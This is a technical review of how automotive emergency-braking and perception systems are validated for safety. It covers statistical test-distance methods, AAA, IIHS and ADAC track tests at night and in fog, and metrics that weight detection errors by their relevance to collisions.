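The required test distance also depends on the system's architecture. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues for separate camera and radar-lidar channels, each able to support safe driving alone, because sensors that feed a single fused channel are not independent. Gottschalk and colleagues likewise find that a system with one network for all the sensors has to undergo the direct test. However, a car that brakes on a detection from either channel also brakes for the false positives of both. Betschinske and colleagues doubt that a fully independent second channel is economical or desirable for a function as complex as emergency braking, and see more use for redundancy in smaller parts of a system.

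### Sequential tests and prior knowledge

In the fixed test, a single false braking sends the count back to zero. A sequential test avoids this by comparing two hypotheses as the distance grows: that the system brakes falsely at the accepted rate r₀, or at some lower rate r₁. After d kilometres and k false brakings, the statistician Abraham Wald's version of the test calculates

ln(ratio) = (r₀ − r₁) · d − k · ln(r₀ / r₁)

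The ratio is the probability of the results under the lower rate divided by their probability under the accepted rate. The system passes if the ratio rises high enough and fails if it falls low enough.

Suppose r₀ is one false braking per million km and r₁ is a tenth of that. The team accepts a chance of about 5 percent of passing a system at the limit, and about 20 percent of failing one that is ten times as safe. The system passes after 3.1 million km without a false braking, and each false braking adds 2.6 million km to the distance required. The system fails if a false braking occurs in the first 0.8 million km. The shortest distance to a pass is therefore no shorter than in the fixed test, but a good system can still pass after one false braking later in the test.

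Betschinske and colleagues warn that the guarantee holds only if neither hypothesis is more lenient than the acceptance criterion. In 2024, Almasri, Fan and Mudunuri proposed a version of the test that compares a barely acceptable system with a worse one. It needs less driving, but a system somewhat below the required standard can pass too easily.

Bayesian statistics, which Zhao and colleagues used to assess software updates, can also shorten the test. The team's initial belief about the false braking rate is a distribution called the prior, and the version updated with test data is the posterior. With a flat prior, which favours no rate over another, the system must drive 3.0 million km without an event, as in the fixed test, before the posterior gives a 95 percent probability that it meets the criterion. With Jeffreys' prior, another common choice that is supposed to add little information,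 the distance is only 1.9 million km, because that prior puts more weight on rates near zero. This reduction of more than a third comes from the choice of prior, not from any new evidence about the car.

A prior can also include real knowledge, and ISO 21448 allows a team to use experience from earlier vehicle programmes. Suppose the previous model drove 2.0 million km without a false braking. If the team starts from a flat prior and counts all of this distance, the new model needs only 1.0 million km more. If it counts half, the new model needs 2.0 million km more. The formula does not determine how much to count, so the team faces the same problem as after a software update. Until there is an accepted method, Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior, which does not reduce the test distance.

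### Difficult routes and near misses

A team can also try to learn more from each kilometre. If the detector performs poorly in snow, the test cars could do half of their driving in snow, even though customers do only 5 percent of theirs there. The team then has to correct for the extra snow statistically. Importance sampling does this by counting each false braking in snow as a tenth of an event and each one elsewhere as 1.9 events. The correction is simple for one condition but harder for a real route, which combines road layout, traffic, weather and light. Betschinske and colleagues found no study that had used importance sampling to justify a shorter road test.

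Extreme value analysis uses near misses to estimate the rate of events too rare to observe. The team measures how close the car came to a collision in each encounter, fits a distribution to the closest ones and extrapolates to contact. Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson did this with recordings of ordinary driving and obtained collision rates consistent with traffic statistics, from much less driving than the fixed test requires. But the estimates varied considerably with the measure of closeness. The extrapolation also assumes that collisions are the extreme end of the same process that produces near misses. This is plausible for a car that brakes slightly late, but less so for a detector that occasionally fails to detect an object at all.

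### Replay, scenarios and credible simulation

Companies already replay recorded sensor data to new software. If they have validated the replay and the hardware stays the same, this can avoid a new test drive for every update. Changing the camera or its position changes the input. In 2021, the supplier ZF announced a system that converts existing recordings into what new sensors would have captured, but Betschinske and colleagues found no public description of how it works.

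Scenario-based testing replaces long stretches of uneventful driving with selected situations. Ploeg, de Gelder and colleagues (2021), in *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles*, designed such a procedure for road approval in Singapore. They extract scenarios from driving data and describe each one by parameters, such as the speed and distance of a car that cuts in. They then estimate how often each value occurs and generate new versions of the scenarios, with extra weight on the dangerous extremes. The automated car goes through these in simulation, then through a smaller set on a test track and in traffic. If the authority approves the car, the developer continues to upload driving data so the authority can monitor it and add scenarios.

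De Gelder and colleagues calculate a rate from such tests by multiplying how often each scenario occurs per hour by the chance of an undesired event in it, then adding the results. Putze and colleagues object to this for the same reason they object to the standard's formula. The frequencies came from human drivers on a prescribed route, and an automated car may meet the scenarios at different rates because of how it drives.

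Simulations also leave gaps in coverage. A simulation can test a cut-in at 20 m and at 25 m, but the results apply to the distances in between only if the car's behaviour changes smoothly, which research cited by Betschinske and colleagues shows is not always true. ISO 34505 (ISO, 2025), published in June 2025 for systems from Level 3 upwards, describes how to evaluate test scenarios by frequency, criticality and complexity, and how to assess their coverage. Betschinske and colleagues, writing a month earlier, had found no specific coverage thresholds in the research literature.

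The simulation must also be accurate enough for its results to count. ISO (2026) published ISO/PAS 34506, *Qualification of virtual test environments*, on 7 October 2026 to address this. It sets criteria and procedures for assessing a virtual test environment both in open loop, where the system's output does not affect its later inputs, and in closed loop, where it does. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, the assessment covers how well the environment performs and how it was developed and used. Manufacturers can include the result in their evidence under the recently adopted UN Regulation No. 185, but must still meet the regulation's requirements.

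ISO/PAS 34506 does not cover the validation of individual models, such as those of a sensor or the vehicle's dynamics. For SOTIF, the sensor model is often the critical part, because if a simulated camera handles a low sun better than the real one, the test will miss the insufficiency it is meant to find. A developer therefore has to compare the sensor model with real recordings separately. The scenarios and their frequencies also come from road driving, so Betschinske and colleagues expect some dependence on road driving to remain even if simulation becomes much more accurate.

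## Controlled tests of sensors and detectors in difficult conditions

Ordinary driving mixes many conditions, so engineers can rarely tell which of them made a system fail. On a test track, they can change one condition, such as the light or a pedestrian's clothing, and keep the others the same. If the result changes with it over repeated runs, they have evidence that the condition triggers the failure and a measure of how large its effect is.

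### Pedestrian braking at night

The American Automobile Association tested pedestrian automatic emergency braking on four production cars, and its *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) lists the outcome of every run. Each car drove at 40 km/h along dry, straight asphalt while a robotic platform carried an adult dummy across its path at walking pace. The night runs used low beams and no street lighting. The test driver released the accelerator within half a second of any warning but did not brake. If the car or the dummy strayed from its set speed or path, the team repeated the run.

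The dummy wore either its standard clothing or the outfit American road workers wear, a fluorescent shirt and trousers with retroreflective material, which sends light back towards its source. The table shows how many times each car avoided the dummy in five runs.

| Car | Day, standard clothing | Day, high-visibility | Night, standard clothing | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
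| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| All four | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

In AAA's 2019 test of earlier versions of the same models, no car warned or braked in any of 16 night runs. Avoiding 12 of 20 collisions is a large improvement, but the average is a poor guide to how an individual car performs or how clothing affects the result. With high-visibility clothing, the cars together avoided slightly more collisions at night, although the Accord stopped responding altogether.

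Five runs per condition can reveal only large effects. The Accord responded in three night runs with standard clothing and in none with high-visibility clothing. If clothing made no difference, all three responses would still fall on the standard-clothing runs 8 percent of the time, so this is at best weak evidence that clothing mattered. The evidence for a difference between day and night is much stronger. With the dummy in high-visibility clothing, the Accord braked in all five day runs and in none of the five night runs, a split that would happen by chance once in 252 times. Avoiding the dummy in all five runs is also weak evidence of reliability, because a car that hits it in 45 percent of runs has a 5 percent chance of avoiding it five times in a row.

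The measurements also indicate that darkness causes the collisions by delaying or preventing braking. By day, the Accord began braking more than 11 m from the dummy. At night, when it responded at all, it began braking between 5.9 and 9.9 m away. A car at 40 km/h needs about 6.3 m to stop under full braking. In the run where the Accord began braking at 5.9 m, it hit the dummy at 17.5 km/h.

The Tesla's daytime result shows how much the test procedure can affect the outcome. With the dummy in standard clothing, the car gave a warning in every run but never applied its emergency brakes. When the test driver released the accelerator, the electric motor slowed the car, which was enough to avoid the dummy in three runs. In the other two, the car hit it at about 26 km/h. The car would not have slowed this way for a driver who ignored the warning.

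### Reflective clothing and street lighting

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, had already found a problem with reflective clothing. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three small SUVs from 2023 at 40 km/h. Each car made up to three runs for each combination of three street lighting levels, four sets of clothing and two crossing directions, with additional runs using high beams. Over 167 runs, the Subaru Forester hit the pedestrian dummy in 2 percent of its runs, the Honda CR-V in 84 percent and the Mazda CX-5 in 88 percent.

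Kidd and Spivey varied lighting and clothing together, so they could see how the two interact. The table gives the Mazda's average reduction in speed before impact with low beams on. A reduction of 100 percent means the car stopped in time.

| Clothing | No street lighting | 10 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| Reflective jacket over black | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| White | About 34% | About 34% | About 34% |
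| Black with reflective strips on limbs and joints | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The brightest setting was 20 lux, the level the US Federal Highway Administration recommends at crosswalks. This lighting helped the Mazda greatly when the dummy wore black but hardly at all when the dummy wore white, so testing only one kind of clothing would have given a misleading answer about street lighting. The jacket helped the Mazda in the dark, but the Honda never slowed down in runs with the jacket or the strips.

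Reflective strips on the joints help human drivers by revealing the movement of a walking person. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the braking systems may have registered strips on black clothing as separate pieces rather than a complete human shape. They left open whether real workwear, which has strips on bright fluorescent fabric, would cause the same failure. AAA's results show that it can, at least for the Accord.

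Night tests by the German automobile club ADAC suggest that the weakness is common. *ADAC-Studie* (Hesse, 2026) covers six cars: the Mercedes CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra. All six avoided an adult dummy in an ordinary high-visibility vest, but almost all reacted too late or not at all when it wore standard reflective workwear. All six also detected a child dummy in dark clothing, but nearly all failed when it wore reflective clothing and a school bag. Only the Mercedes detected a child dummy in reflective clothing that ran out from behind a parked car.

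The results show how each car responded to pedestrians in different clothing, which is the comparison that matters for finding a triggering condition. They do not rank the six cars, because ADAC set a separate test speed for each. ADAC suspects that the failures come more from the software that classifies road users than from the sensors, and expects that updates could fix many of them. Hesse adds that pedestrians should keep wearing reflective clothing because it makes them much easier for human drivers to see.

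Kidd and Spivey suggest that the tests themselves may be a cause. Testing organisations use dummies that meet detailed requirements, which may encourage developers to design detection software too narrowly around those dummies. If so, a good score partly reflects how well a system recognises the standard dummy.

### Rain and fog

An older AAA test measured how simulated moderate to heavy rain affected braking for a stopped vehicle. *AAA research reveals that heavy rain often defeats ADAS functions* (Butcher, 2021) reports collisions in 17 percent of runs at 40 km/h and 33 percent at 56 km/h.

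ADAC has since tested six newer cars in a weather hall in Roding, Germany, where the engineering company AVL can produce rain and fog of set intensity. According to 4activeSystems' *ADAC Tests Emergency Braking Assist Systems in Rain and Fog*, a page by the company that supplied the dummies, the cars approached a stationary car target and a crossing adult dummy at 30 km/h, with several runs for each test. ADAC also used a spotlight to imitate a low sun shining through fog. No car handled every scenario without error, as Avto-magazin's *Megla in dež razkrivata nevarno slabost sodobnih avtomobilov* (2026) reports:

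- The Mercedes CLA did best and braked in time even in dense fog, but once it began braking for a pedestrian and then broke off for no apparent reason.
- The Nio EL6, which has both radar and a camera, did reasonably well overall but reacted inadequately or not at all when visibility fell below 20 m.
- The Tesla, which uses only cameras, coped with rain and light fog. In harder conditions it detected obstacles or gave a warning but did not brake.
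- The BYD was weak in nearly all conditions and practically stopped responding in heavy rain and dense fog, without warning the driver.

A simple model of light in fog helps to explain these results. Over a distance d, the share of an object's contrast that survives is

t = e^(−β·d)

where β measures how dense the fog is. Visibility is usually defined as the distance at which 5 percent of the contrast remains, so a visibility of 20 m corresponds to a β of about 0.15 per metre. A camera then receives 22 percent of the contrast of an object 10 m away. A lidar pulse has to travel there and back, so only 5 percent of its usual return arrives. Radar waves are far longer than fog droplets are wide and pass through almost unweakened.

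The Nio's radar should therefore have kept working in dense fog. A plausible explanation is that its software brakes only for objects the camera also detects, but a test of the complete car cannot establish this. The fog also left enough room to brake, since a car at 30 km/h takes 2.4 seconds to cover 20 m and can stop in less than half that distance.

Euro NCAP, the European organisation that gives new cars their star ratings, has begun to reward consistent performance in varied conditions. Palao, Schram and colleagues describe the aim in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* as moving beyond idealised test conditions. Euro NCAP's July 2026 protocol, *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions*, adds "robustness layers" to each scenario, including night, sun glare and the target's appearance. The scenario in which a pedestrian crosses from the near side has ten applicable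 layers. If the manufacturer claims four of them, the car can earn at most four tenths of the robustness points.

The protocol uses a verification test for layers such as the target's speed, but "field data" for the target's appearance and for sun glare. The assessment may therefore rely most on manufacturers' own evidence for the conditions that caused trouble in the IIHS and ADAC tests. A manufacturer can also choose not to claim a layer, and the only penalty is losing the points for that layer.

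### Altered images and lidar data

Track tests show what a complete car does, but each run takes time and covers one scene. Researchers can test a detector on far more scenes by altering recorded data. They take labelled images from clear weather, add artificial fog, rain, snow, glare or sensor noise at several strengths, and run the same detector on every version. For fog, the usual calculation uses t from the formula above:

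foggy image = t · clear image + (1 − t) · colour of the fog

Distant objects fade more than near ones because the fraction of light transmitted, t, falls with distance. A program can remove lidar points to imitate lost returns and add false points to imitate snowflakes.

The comparison is precise because the scene stays the same. If a detector finds 90 percent of pedestrians in the clear images and 45 percent in the foggy ones, the artificial fog alone accounts for the loss. Averaging over many alterations gives a single score, but it can hide a complete failure in one condition, as AAA's averages hid the Accord's performance.

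Artificial weather is also simpler than real weather. The fog formula leaves out water on the lens, reflections from wet asphalt and the glow of the car's own headlights in the droplets. Once a set of alterations becomes a public benchmark, developers can train detectors on the same artificial fog, and the detectors' scores may improve more than their performance in real fog.

Recordings from real bad weather avoid these problems but do not allow an exact comparison, because a rainy drive also differs from a dry one in traffic, light and route. Such recordings are also scarce, as Patel and Jung found with nuScenes. A weather hall combines real water droplets with a repeatable scene, but only for the few scenes that fit inside it.

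The same method can test newer kinds of driving software, with changes to what it measures. An end-to-end network may output only a planned path, so researchers have to compare the paths it plans with and without fog. A different path is not necessarily an error, since slowing down in fog is sensible. Vision-language models, which answer questions about a scene in words, need another control, in which testers ask the same questions with the image removed. If the answers hardly change, the model was relying on the wording of the questions, and its steady score in fog does not measure how well it perceives the scene.

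### From suspected condition to threshold

In *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023) set out a procedure for testing suspected conditions one at a time. They apply it to SPIDER, a mobile robot used as a hardware-in-the-loop rig, meaning that the tests use real sensors and computers. The robot has a lidar at each of its four corners, and at least two of them cover every point around it. The software combines their data into a grid of occupied spaces and triggers the emergency brake when an object comes too close.

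The team starts by defining a nominal scenario, in which nothing should go wrong. SPIDER drives at constant speed along a straight, dry road in clear weather towards a stationary object. The distance at which it has to brake is

d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / (2b)

where v is the speed, ρ the response time, a the highest acceleration and b the deceleration the robot can rely on. The first two terms give the distance it covers before braking begins, assuming the worst case in which it is still accelerating. The last term is the braking distance. With the team's values of 50 km/h, 1 second, 2 m/s² and 5 m/s², SPIDER has to brake 40.1 m from the object.

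Next, the team selects suspected conditions from a database that divides weather, lighting and road conditions into finer categories. It adds a single condition to the nominal scenario so that the cause of any change is clear. Experts then judge which part of the system the condition could affect and what hazard might follow. The team's analysis sheet contains these examples:

| Suspected condition | Definition | Expected effect | Hazard | Proposed measure |
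|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy snow | Visibility below 500 m and more than 5 mm of precipitation an hour | Lidar range falls | Robot stops too late | Add radar |
| Heavy fog | Visibility below 200 m | Lidar reports fog as objects | Robot brakes for nothing | Improve detection, add other sensors |
| Heavy rain | More than 7.6 mm an hour | Wet road lengthens braking | Robot stops too late | Detect rain and assume weaker braking |

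These entries are still expert predictions. To test them, the team measures the robot's behaviour in the nominal scenario, for example its time to collision (the distance to the object divided by the speed), and sets acceptable limits. It then repeats the measurement with the suspected condition added. If the results fall outside the limits, the condition is confirmed.

In the heavy rain example, SPIDER travels at a constant 50 km/h and covers 13.9 m during its response time, which leaves 26.2 m for braking. Stopping within that distance takes a deceleration of at least 3.7 m/s², so rain causes a collision in this scenario only if it reduces the deceleration below that threshold. If rain lowers it from 5 to 4 m/s², the robot still stops about 2 m short of the object, because the formula allowed for acceleration that did not happen. The threshold is more useful to an engineer than a label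 such as "heavy rain".

Perception thresholds are less sharp. The Accord responded in three of five nearly identical night runs, so a team testing it in gradually dimmer light would find a range of light levels over which the chance of braking falls. The team would have to repeat the runs at each level and decide what chance of failure it can accept.

To run many such tests by computer, a team has to describe each condition in numbers. In *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023), Expósito Jiménez, Winkler and colleagues do this with AVL's test software. They define heavy snow as visibility of at most 500 m, illuminance of 1 to 2,000 lux and road friction multiplied by 0.8. For heavy snow at night, the software applies the stricter light limit of less than 1 lux. It then compares each set of results with the nominal case to find the values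 at which the condition begins to affect the results.

Reducing weather conditions to three numbers for visibility, light and friction can leave out the property that causes a failure. The SPIDER analysis warns that snow can create ghost points in lidar data, which these numbers do not describe. A simulation based on them could show that the car stops too late in snow without showing that it also brakes for ghost points.

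### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

Developers cannot test every condition in advance, so some systems include a monitor designed to detect out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. The university in Magdeburg (OVGU, 2026) is developing machine vision that assesses its own reliability. The university argues that a vehicle must detect its own uncertainty before it reacts wrongly, because raindrops and snowflakes can appear as obstacles and fog can weaken or scatter signals.

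A monitor scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. One simple score is the detector's lack of confidence, although a network can be highly confident in a wrong answer. Another measures how far the network's internal response to an image is from its responses to the training images. A third uses a separate network trained to compress and rebuild familiar images, where a poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unfamiliar. SMIRK, a research system for pedestrian braking, uses the third method.

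Researchers test a monitor by showing it a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The miss rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that raise no alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that do. Changing the alarm threshold to reduce one rate raises the other, so a result needs both figures. Researchers often set the threshold to catch 95 percent of the unfamiliar inputs and report the false alarm rate at that setting. Another common measure, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that the monitor scores a random unfamiliar input higher than a random familiar one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect monitor.

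Suppose a monitor catches 95 percent of unfamiliar images and gives a false alarm for 5 percent of familiar ones. In a test where half of the images are unfamiliar, 95 percent of its alarms are correct, but if only one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar on the road, fewer than 2 percent of its alarms there are correct. At ten images a second, it would give a false alarm every two seconds on average. A car could not brake or hand over control each time, so the developer would have to raise the alarm threshold and miss more unfamiliar images, or require several alarms in a row before the car responds.

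Unfamiliar inputs are not the same as dangerous ones. A pedestrian in reflective workwear occupies a small part of an otherwise normal night scene, so a monitor that scores the whole image for unfamiliarity may not flag it. A more relevant test counts how many of the detector's errors the monitor catches and how often it interrupts correct operation.

Track tests of production cars can record whether each failure came with a warning. In ADAC's fog test, the BYD failed without one. At Level 2, a notice that the system was no longer available would at least have told the driver not to expect help.

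### The size of an effect and its frequency

A controlled test measures the effect of a condition, but the risk also depends on how often drivers meet it. If a condition raises the chance of missing a pedestrian by 60 percentage points but is present in only 1 percent of encounters, it adds 0.6 points to the overall miss rate. A condition that raises the chance by only 5 points but is present in half of all encounters adds 2.5 points. Track tests can measure how much each condition raises the chance of a miss, but data on how often it occurs have to come from traffic.

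AAA cites an estimate that 77 percent of pedestrian deaths in the United States in 2023 happened at night. Crash records agree with the early track results. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* reports that automatic braking for pedestrians reduces pedestrian crashes by 27 percent overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads. These tests give no comparable figure for reflective clothing, so we cannot tell from them how many people this failure has injured.

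Tests also cover only the conditions their designers thought to include. IIHS introduced a night test in 2022 because so many pedestrian crashes happen on dark roads, and four of the first 23 vehicles earned its top rating, according to IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022). Reflective workwear is still missing from the prescribed test scenarios, even though the people who wear it work beside moving traffic.

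## Measuring which perception errors matter for safety

In a track test, the car either stops before the dummy or hits it. A test on recorded data produces thousands of small detection errors, and the developer has to work out which of them could hurt someone. The safety standards give little help. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) found that the standards leave the details of perception tests to the developer.

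### Overlap, precision and recall

A detector draws a box around each object it finds, and a tester compares this with the true box that a person has labelled. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU = area(P ∩ G) / area(P ∪ G)

Suppose a detector places a 4.5 m long car 1 m too far away. Seen from above, the predicted and true boxes share 3.5 m of length and together cover 5.5 m, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 0.64. The KITTI benchmark requires 0.7 for a car. It therefore counts the prediction as a false positive and the real car as a false negative.

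Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports:

precision = TP / (TP + FP), recall = TP / (TP + FN)

TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the detector's score threshold changes. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of this value over all object classes. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) calls mAP the standard metric for detectors. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) combines mAP with errors in position, size, heading and speed.

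None of these scores depends on where an object is relative to the car's path. A test set might contain ten street scenes, each with ten labelled road users. One is a child 10 m ahead in the car's lane, one is a parked car 50 m away in a side street, and the other eight are 25 m away and outside the lane. Detector A misses the parked car in every scene, and detector B misses the child in every scene. Each finds 90 of the 100 road users and reports five that do not exist, so both have a recall of 90 percent and a precision of 95 percent. If all road users are treated as one class and both detectors rank their true and false reports in the same order, they also have the same average precision.

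Scoring pedestrians separately would expose detector B here. In a large dataset it might not, because a pedestrian score gives a child in the lane the same weight as an adult on the far pavement.

### Weighting and filtering errors

The simplest correction is to weight each object by 1/distance. The child then counts five times as much as the parked car. Detector A's recall rises to 95 percent and detector B's falls to 77 percent.

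Distance is a crude measure of danger because it ignores speed. Time to collision, which Hayward introduced in 1972, accounts for speed. For example, a car travelling at 36 km/h would reach a child 10 metres ahead in one second. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticises such measures because they treat only objects on a collision course as critical and need a threshold to separate critical objects from the rest. Such measures also assume constant speeds, so they underestimate the danger from a vehicle ahead that is starting to brake.

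Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, calculate how hard the car would have to brake. For a stationary object in its path at a distance R, a closing speed Δv and a response time ρ, the deceleration is

a = Δv² / (2 · (R − Δv · ρ))

With their response time of 0.3 seconds, avoiding the child requires braking at 7.1 m/s², which is emergency braking. For a missed object, they record the highest braking required while the detector misses it. For a ghost object, they multiply the average braking by how long the ghost lasts, because long needless braking disrupts traffic more than brief braking does.

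Judging systems by the unnecessary braking their errors cause, rather than by the number of errors, can change which system looks better. On nuScenes, a program called AB3DMOT produced fewer ghost cars than another, CenterPoint (36,239 against 40,172), but its ghosts lasted longer and accounted for about 50 percent more unnecessary braking. The braking totals are useful only for ranking, because some scores are physically impossible. The worst single ghost scored a speed loss of 200 m/s, which is far faster than any road car can travel.

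*EPSM* (2025) combines time to collision with likely injury severity and an assessment of lane detection. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) merges the quality of a detection, its relevance and the time it took into one number. A single number makes systems easy to compare, but developers have to justify how they weigh inaccurate bounding boxes against late detections.

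A metric can also ignore all errors outside the zone where they could contribute to a crash. In the ten street scenes, only the child is in the car's path, so recall inside the zone is 100 percent for detector A and zero for detector B.

Drawing the zone is difficult. Kaul and colleagues surround each vehicle with an ellipse of the positions it might reach and keep an error if the ellipses overlap within five seconds. The ellipse extends sideways by

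W/2 + ½ · a · τ²

where W is the vehicle's width, a its sideways acceleration and τ the time ahead. With their values of 1.8 m and 2 m/s², it reaches 26 m to each side after five seconds, well beyond the oncoming lanes. This filter kept 98 percent of the missed objects, and about 90 percent of the missed cars it rated critical on nuScenes were outside the car's path. A stricter filter, which extends a single path for each vehicle, kept only 2 percent. It would also discard a cyclist who is about to swerve into the lane. Neither filter uses a map of the lanes.

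Even with the wide filter, between 65 and 93 percent of errors fell below the thresholds for critical braking. Kaul and colleagues recommend using their metrics to find recordings worth examining more closely, not to certify safety.

### Boxes that are too far away

Placing an object 1 m too far away is more dangerous than placing it 1 m too close, because the car brakes later. IoU is 0.64 in both cases. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, correct this by giving more weight to the parts of the true box that are nearest to the car. At a point whose distance from the car is r, the weight is

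w = (r_centre / r)^α

where r_centre is the distance to the middle of the true box and α sets the strength of the effect. Their measure, EC-IoU, uses this weight for the true box and for the area it shares with the prediction. For a car centred 10 m straight ahead and an α of 2, a prediction 1 m too close scores about 0.70 and one 1 m too far away about 0.57.

Liao and colleagues applied EC-IoU to a system that combines a vehicle's sensors with roadside sensors. Adding the roadside lidar raised the vehicle's lidar score from 57.0 to 67.5 percent when measured by ordinary overlap, but by only 0.7 points when measured by EC-IoU. The gain was smaller because the combined system tended to place objects slightly too far from the car, a bias that the ordinary score did not reveal.

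### Comparing the plans

An error matters to the car's behaviour only if it changes what the car does. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, turned this idea into a metric called planning KL-divergence (PKL). They trained a neural network on 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths to predict where a car will be at each moment over the next few seconds, given the objects around it. They run this planner once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, then add up the differences between the two predictions:

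PKL = Σ D(p(x_t | true objects) ‖ p(x_t | detected objects))

Here x_t is the car's position at time t, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P · ln(P / Q)

Suppose the planner can only stop or continue. It gives stopping a probability of 0.9 if the child is in its input and 0.1 if not. The divergence is 0.9 · ln 9 + 0.1 · ln(1/9), or about 1.76. Leaving out the parked car does not change the plan, so the divergence is zero. When Philion and colleagues showed people scenes on which PKL and the standard metrics disagreed, they sided with PKL 79 percent of the time.

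However, a changed plan is not always worse. If a missed object makes the planner pass an obstacle on the left instead of the right, PKL can be large even though both paths are safe. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) similarly argues that PKL leaves out the context of the environment and misjudges how serious errors are in many common situations. PKL also depends on the planner. If the planner has learned to ignore children, failing to detect a child would not increase PKL.

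### Which scores track collisions

Schreier and colleagues tested these ideas by installing 16 lidar detectors, one after another, in the same simulated car and driving each around 36 urban routes in dense traffic. They then correlated the detectors' detection scores with their number of collisions and with a driving score that also rewards finishing the route. A correlation of 1 would mean the detection score tracked the result perfectly.

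| Score | Correlation with collisions | Correlation with driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision weighted by 1/distance | 0.955 | Below 0.805 |
| NDS | 0.907 | 0.852 |
| Average precision | 0.903 | 0.805 |
| Average difference between plans | 0.770 | 0.784 |
| Difference between the plans' end points | 0.653 | 0.703 |

Comparing plans, which seems closest to actual driving, did worst on collisions. Schreier and colleagues measured the distance between plans in metres and did not test PKL, so their result is stronger evidence against the general approach than against PKL. Weighting by distance did best on collisions, but it also favoured defensive cars that completed less of their routes.

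Sixteen detectors are too few to rank the highest correlations reliably. The 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.903 runs from about 0.74 to 0.97, which includes 0.955. The detectors were also eight designs, each at two stages of training, so they provide less evidence than sixteen independent detectors would.

In a separate simulation, Liao and colleagues found that collisions had a correlation of only 0.70 with mAP and 0.81 with NDS. The correlation rose to 0.93 when they combined NDS with a check that each predicted box covers the object as seen from the car and is no farther away than the object. The two studies disagree about how good mAP is, but in both, a score that emphasised the space near the car tracked collisions better than mAP did.

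Liao and colleagues also added EC-IoU to the training of SparseDrive, a network that handles both perception and planning. The share of its planned paths that led to a collision fell from 0.111 to 0.078 percent, but its NDS fell too, from 52.4 to 51.5. A team that selected networks by NDS would have rejected the version with fewer collisions. The test used recordings, in which other road users cannot react to the car, so the improvement in real traffic could be larger or smaller.

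These correlations come from comparing whole detectors, so they do not show that a metric can identify the particular miss that will cause a crash. One frame is rarely enough to determine that.

### Errors that persist

At ten frames a second, a detector that misses a pedestrian has another chance a tenth of a second later. How much this helps depends on whether the misses are independent. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in 10 percent of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability of ten in a row is 0.1¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion. If they are fully dependent, so that the detector finds a given pedestrian in every frame or in none, the probability is 1 in 10.

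Real detectors lie in between. If a miss is followed by another miss 90 percent of the time, the probability of ten misses in a row is 0.1 · 0.9⁹, or about 1 in 26. The average miss rate is 10 percent in all three cases, so it cannot distinguish them.

The cause of an error affects how long it lasts. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) compare rain with a reflective car. Raindrops disturb each lidar scan differently, so a detector may misplace a vehicle in one scan and locate it correctly in the next. A car's unusually reflective surface causes the same error for as long as the car is in view.

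Czarnecki and Kuwajima built time into the standard's causal model and called the result STEAM, the SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model. In STEAM, a hazardous error pattern specifies the size and timing of the errors in one component that can lead to hazardous behaviour. A hazardous behaviour pattern does the same for the movement of the whole vehicle. Their companion method, MoSAFE, starts with the vehicle's behaviour and works backwards through the software to the detector.

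In one example, a car travelling at 54 km/h approaches a stationary vehicle. Normally it brakes gently for 15 seconds and stops 5 m short of the vehicle. If it brakes at only half the required strength throughout, it still stops in time, less than 2 m past its normal stopping point, because it keeps recalculating how hard to brake. An interruption in braking, during which the car may even accelerate, is much more dangerous.

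| Total time without braking | Worst possible impact speed | Severity class in ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.97 s | No collision | None |
| 1.97–2.29 s | 19 km/h | S0, the mildest |
| 2.29–2.76 s | 28 km/h | S1 |
| 2.76–3.57 s | 37 km/h | S2 |
| Over 3.57 s | 54 km/h | S3, the most severe |

The table gives the worst case for each duration because impact speed also depends on when an interruption happens. One interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment leads to the same impact speed as two interruptions at less harmful moments that total 4 seconds.

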